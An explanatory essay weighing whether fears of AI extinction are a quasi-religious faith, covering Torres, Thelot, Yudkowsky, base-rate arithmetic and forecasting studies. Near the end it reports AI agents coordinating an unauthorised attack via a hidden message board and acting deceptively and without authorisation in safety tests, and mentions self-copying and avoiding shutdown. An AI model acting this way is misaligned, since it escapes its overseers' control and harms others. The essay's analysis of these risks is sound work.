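### Whether believers act on it

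Brennan replies that moral philosophers of every kind discuss repugnant thought experiments, and that hardly anyone acts on them. Philosophers use the term "Pascal's mugging" for arguments in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else. According to Brennan, longtermists generally treat these as paradoxes to be solved. Most people who have reorganised their lives around AI risk expect powerful AI within decades and don't think they are betting on a one-in-a-billion chance.

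Effective altruists also talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument past the point where its conclusions become monstrous. Brennan defends this by arguing that human reason is fallible, so a person who concludes that genocide is justified has almost certainly made a mistake. Because nobody can say in a principled way where to get off, as Brennan admits, the safeguard depends on good sense, which some people lack.

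Bankman-Fried, the obvious example, took a job in finance to give money away and later committed an enormous fraud. Brennan answers that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud and that every large movement contains people who do evil things. That is true, but a movement that teaches people to make money for the greater good should expect some of them to be careless about how they make it.

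Torres's most troubling quotation comes from Yudkowsky. Asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough people should survive to form a viable population, because there would then still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". This answer does depend on concern for the distant future. Someone who counted only living people could also prefer a terrible war to the death of everyone, but they would have no reason to set the limit at the number needed to repopulate the earth.

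Yudkowsky's actual proposal is less extreme than that, an international treaty that would allow strikes on data centres in countries that defy it, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan observes that governments have weighed nuclear risks against other dangers since 1945, and that Torres, who also wants a moratorium, hasn't explained how to enforce one without force.

### Whether believers want humanity to end

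In the April 2025 column for Truthdig, Torres distinguishes the belief that digital beings will replace us from the belief that they should. Musk appears to hold only the first, since he also says biological intelligence can serve as "a backstop".

Torres attributes the second to the Google co-founder Larry Page, quoting a statement that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote those words in *Life 3.0* (2017) to summarise what he had heard Page argue at a party. In Tegmark's summary, Page argues that digital minds should be free but doesn't argue that humans should die. Tegmark also recalls Page accusing Musk of being "specieist" for favouring humans, so two of the most powerful people in Torres's story disagreed on this question.

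The case against Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), is much stronger. Sutton grants that AI "could displace us from existence" and says we should "embrace and prepare for" the succession. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier reports that young AI researchers said similar things over lunch in Palo Alto and gave them as one reason for not having children. It is fair to find these views alarming, but nobody has shown that the people who hold them are numerous or that they set policy at the leading companies.

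Yudkowsky is the hardest to classify. Besides his remark about sacrificing humanity for kind and happy superintelligences, Torres quotes him as saying that he isn't worried about being replaced by "a better organism", only that the replacement won't be better. Torres infers that Yudkowsky would press a button to end our species if the successor were good enough. Torres may be right, but what Yudkowsky values in an imaginary case doesn't make him a supporter of human extinction in the actual one.

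### The attack on Altman's home

In April 2026 someone attacked Altman's home. To critics, violence of this kind seems to confirm Andreessen's description of the doomers as an "apocalypse cult".

One attack can show that violence is possible, but estimating how likely a believer is to become violent would require knowing how many people hold the same beliefs and harm nobody. An attacker's fear of AI would not be evidence of a utopian faith either, because a person who expects a machine to kill their family has a motive for violence without any hope of paradise. Unlike Andreessen's insult, Torres's theory puts Altman and Andreessen in the same movement as the doomers.

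## Whether resemblance to religion discredits warnings about AI

The third claim is that forecasts about AGI deserve suspicion because they come from something like a faith. Ruby Thelot makes this claim most plainly in *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council. Thelot finds the same plot in religious prophecy and in warnings about superintelligence, and concludes that the warnings deserve less weight in policy and are more revealing of ancient fears that people have repressed.

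The plot has six stages: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot has to combine people who disagree to fill all six. The prophecy comes from optimists, who promise freedom from the body, while the threat to survival comes from doomers, who fear an AI that doesn't share human values. Thelot also writes that the Christian and AI stories both treat the cataclysm as necessary for paradise. But Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent the cataclysm, and in a passage Truthdig quotes they tell readers that "Humanity could still decide not to build it."

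Even if warnings about AI perfectly resembled religious prophecies, Thelot's conclusion would also require that such warnings are usually wrong or that governments can safely ignore them.

### Torres's own view of the danger

Torres doesn't draw Thelot's conclusion. According to Tangermann's *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*, Torres argued in the Washington Post that AI research must slow down or pause, and that governments should impose this if researchers won't. Torres imagined a superintelligence, programmed to bring about world peace, that launches every nuclear weapon on the planet because there can be no war without humans.

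By June 2023 Torres had lost confidence in arguments that AI could kill everyone, because they lacked a believable mechanism. Torres's Truthdig column quotes Bostrom on mosquito-like robots that hunt people down, and Yudkowsky on airborne bacteria that kill everyone at the same moment. A defender of these arguments could answer that a superintelligence's inventions would look like magic to us. Torres replies that if magic is allowed, anything could happen, including our survival.

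In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), Torres was still "quite skeptical" of the doomers. In a footnote, Torres dismissed a much-discussed scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues as mostly science fiction, arguing that each added detail makes a story more believable but less likely to be true.

Together, these two objections mean that a forecast of catastrophe can be criticized for lacking a mechanism if it is vague and for being improbable if it is detailed. Both count against anyone who is sure how the catastrophe will happen. They are weaker against the general claim that a much more capable machine could defeat us, just as we can expect a grandmaster to beat a beginner without predicting a single move. The analogy is limited, though, because chess guarantees the grandmaster a way to win, and the physical world may not offer a machine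 one.

In October 2025 Torres accepted the general claim, comparing humanity to the ants that people destroy when they build a road. Torres relies on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for the view that nobody could ever control a superintelligence. Yampolskiy likens permanent safety in a machine that keeps rewriting itself to perpetual motion. The laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, but Torres cites no comparable law for software.

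Torres expects the pursuit of AGI to be fatal to humanity even if it succeeds, telling Religion News Service that in the best case our species ends up "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". If resembling religious prophecy discredited a forecast, it would discredit Torres's too.

### The genetic fallacy

Judging a belief false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed an early version of the big bang theory, and some physicists disliked the theory because it sounded like Genesis, but it was right. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, likewise argues that when a book claims we are all going to die, the only question that matters is whether the claim is correct.

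A belief's origin can still matter when we are relying on someone's judgment. People who think they may be saving the world have a motive to overrate the danger, because it makes their own lives important. That is a good reason to discount their confidence and check their arguments more carefully. The arguments may still be sound, though, and people who earn their living from AI have a motive to underrate the danger.

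The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) warns readers about motivated reasoning but adds that a person can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right". It also points out that many predicted catastrophes never came, which is a better objection to the warnings than their resemblance to religion.

### What a record of failure proves

The genetic-fallacy reply does not answer this objection, because a bad record is evidence. We distrust a weather forecaster who is always wrong, whatever their motives. How much a bad record should count depends partly on arithmetic, as an example with invented numbers can show.

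Suppose that people have predicted the end of the world 200 times and have been wrong every time. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of success on the next try. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so that a run of failures never brings the estimate down to zero:

(0 + 1) / (200 + 2) = 1/202, or about 0.5%

Now suppose that the 201st warning comes with evidence, and that we would be 20 times likelier to see this evidence if the danger were real than if it weren't. A chance of 1 in 202 is the same as odds of 1 to 201. The evidence multiplies the odds by 20:

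20 / (20 + 201) = 20/221, or about 9%

So after 200 failures, the warning is probably false, but the chance that it is true is far from negligible. That chance is higher than the 5% risk that gave 400 million expected deaths in the earlier calculation. Even a 0.5% risk to 8 billion people gives 40 million expected deaths.

Nobody should take either figure as an estimate of the danger from AI. Laplace's rule would give the same 0.5% to the next man on a street corner with a date, and we would rightly put his chances far lower because we know a good deal about the world besides the record of prophecies. The example also hides a choice about which past predictions belong in the count, known as the choice of reference class. The same evidence gives very different answers for different classes:

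| Failed predictions counted | Chance by Laplace's rule | Chance after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 65% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 9% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 1% |

The result will be near the top of the table if someone counts only scientists' warnings about a specific physical process, and near the bottom if they count every prophecy in every culture, with no arithmetical mistake in either case.

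Other people reject prophecies as a reference class. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study of people who disagree about AI, reports that the sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both comparisons capture something true, but neither settles what will happen when people build a new kind of mind.

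The record also can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down. Survivors will therefore find only failed predictions of extinction, however great the danger was. But most of the entries on Thelot's list come from Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and this argument doesn't explain the failure of predictions of events that people would have been around to record, such as the Second Coming.

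According to Truthdig, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come in 2021, and soon changed the date to 2025. In the early 2000s he expected his own institute to build a superintelligence around 2008 or 2010. People could have lived to see these predictions come true, but they failed. That is a fair reason to distrust his next date, though it is weaker evidence about whether superintelligence would be dangerous whenever it came.

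### Extinction, apocalypse and asteroids

The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan (2020) argues in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* that extinction is a modern idea, which is a reason not to group religious prophecies with warnings of extinction. In an apocalypse, the end has a meaning, and what people value survives in an afterlife, in the gods or in a new creation. Even Lucretius, the Roman poet who wrote of humankind perishing, thought nature would eventually replace everything lost. Extinction means that the universe carries on without us and nothing makes up for the loss. Moynihan thinks people could not imagine this until the last few centuries, when they learned that species die out and that most of space is empty.

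The distinction fits the doomers' fear better than their hopes. There is no judgment or consolation in being taken apart by a machine for one's atoms. But Yudkowsky's alternative is "a glorious transhumanist future", which is much closer to the old religious stories. And as with Löwith and Blumenberg's dispute over the idea of progress, non-religious origins wouldn't make a forecast true.

Secular warnings also have a mixed record. The Guardian's reviewer mentions Thomas Malthus, who feared that population would outgrow the food supply, and Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Y2K may not have been a false alarm, though it can look like one, because programmers spent years repairing software before the date.

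Warnings about asteroid and comet impacts are the best example of warnings that sounded apocalyptic and proved well founded. In 1773 the astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated the chance of a comet hitting the earth, and in 1796 Laplace pointed out that even a small yearly chance adds up over long periods. In the 1830s scientists stopped taking catastrophes seriously as explanations in geology and astronomy, which Moynihan thinks held back research for more than a century. In the 1980s Luis and Walter Alvarez reported findings that persuaded scientists an asteroid or comet had killed the dinosaurs.

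It still took essentially 20 years for people to take the asteroid warnings seriously, the historian of science Matt Stanley says in Inside Science's *Will There Ever Be An Apocalypse?* (2017). The American government now funds work to prevent an impact. Stanley also explains that sound warnings can resemble prophecies because scientists find the language of apocalypse useful for getting the public to respond. If true and false warnings both contain that language, it does little to help us tell them apart. He adds that scientific warnings usually come with a list of ways to prevent the disaster, whereas the usual American Protestant version tells people to repent because they can't prevent it.

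Thelot's example of a secular rescue, scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second, therefore counts against Thelot's conclusion. But it doesn't show that the danger from superintelligence is as well established as the danger from asteroids. Astronomers can study craters from many past impacts, find asteroids and calculate their paths, while no superintelligence has yet existed for anyone to study.

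### Telling faith from risk assessment

Torres's 2016 test was only whether there were good reasons for a forecast. To apply it to AI, we can ask whether the forecasters describe a mechanism, make predictions that others can check, and change their minds when the evidence changes.

The harshest critics of belief in the singularity set too high a standard. They would call believers fideists, people who hold a belief on faith without sufficient argument, even if the singularity eventually happens. Their reasons are that the event is momentous, lies in the future and is unlike anything anyone has seen, and that nobody can deduce it from certain premises, since human minds might do something that ordinary computers can't. But nobody can deduce the next war from certain premises either, and governments still prepare for wars by comparing scenarios and watching for signs that one of them is coming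 true.

The doomers describe a mechanism for the catastrophe they predict. A machine with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, since both would help it reach that goal. If it could also improve its own design, it might become too capable for people to stop. Critics can dispute each step. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the prediction of an intelligence explosion rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) question the evidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

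Examining the mechanism behind a warning can settle whether the warning is right. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. His extinction warning described a mechanism, so other physicists could do calculations on it, and the bomb did not ignite the air. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for superintelligence, which is a weakness in the doomers' case.

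The doomers do less well on checkable predictions. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting events, and 11 experts worried about AI. The study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruist community had recommended the worried experts, so they came from the movement Torres describes. Over eight weeks in 2023, the two groups read, argued and looked for possible events before 2030 that would change their minds.

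The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. One of the best tests they found was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would discover that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the worried group would be reassured if it didn't. Yet they expected the result to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

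Evidence could therefore change beliefs in both groups, but no test they could run by 2030 would settle most of their disagreement. That is uncomfortable for the worried group, which relied more on long chains of theoretical argument. The sceptics also expected powerful AI, giving it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, compared with 88% in the worried group. They put the chance of very bad outcomes from AI within a thousand years at 30%.

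The Forecasting Research Institute's later paper, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, evaluates 169 people's 2022 answers to 38 questions about AI, climate and other subjects. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Accuracy over three years is weak evidence about forecasts for 2100, but both groups underestimated progress in AI, the opposite of what hype would produce.

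The same thing happened with mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. Most of the panel's forecasts had been far more modest than the claims by heads of AI companies that superintelligence was imminent.

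Forecasters have also revised their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's importance by 2040. On a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts also predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR had recorded a model at 3.1 hours on this measure before the survey closed.

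Among those who accepted that AGI would arrive this century, the median predicted date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates do not suggest that they expected the world to end soon.

Changing a date isn't enough to show that a forecaster is responding to evidence, because religious movements do it too. When the Second Coming didn't happen by the spring of 1844, followers of the American preacher William Miller moved their predicted date to October. Revisions are more convincing when people make them before the date has passed, and in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* describes how Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates for AGI later during 2025, then earlier in 2026.

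### Four claims to judge separately

A person can pass these tests on one claim about AI and fail them on another. The claim that AI is becoming more capable has the strongest support. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents completing some tasks that would take people weeks. The best agent still failed on more than half of the freelance projects, so this isn't superintelligence, but the evidence of improvement doesn't depend on faith.

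There is now good evidence that AI agents sometimes act against instructions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns OpenAI agents that used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on another company over several days. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports on a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. The sceptics in the 2023 study wanted this kind of demonstration, though their test, an AI that copies itself and avoids shutdown, was more demanding. The evidence shows that developers don't fully control their agents, but not that the agents want to harm humanity or that people couldn't stop them.

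Extinction is much less certain. The doomers' account of how it would happen includes capable machines that disobey, so evidence of capability and disobedience makes extinction somewhat more likely. But the machines would also have to become far more capable than people, escape every attempt to regain control and find a way to kill everyone. Torres cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about one in ten for an existential catastrophe from AI within a century, and Yudkowsky's of above 95% for annihilation. Both estimates are judgments rather than measurements, and nobody has good enough grounds to say either 95% or zero.

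People can take extinction seriously without sharing Yudkowsky's certainty. In The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, Yoshua Bengio argues that even a small chance of extinction is unacceptable. His argument depends on how small the chance is and what it would cost to reduce it, which are ordinary policy questions.

The promise of immortality and a cosmic utopia has the weakest support. AI may speed up medicine and so lengthen lives, but that wouldn't make them endless. AI's progress at completing freelance projects is no evidence that a copy of someone's mind would still be that person. Yudkowsky has described the happy future as "beings of light having lots of fun" in a vast computer powered by the sun. Whether that would be good is a question of values that can't be settled with a benchmark. The charge of faith fits this hope best,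 and people can give up the hope and still fear extinction as much as before, as Torres did.
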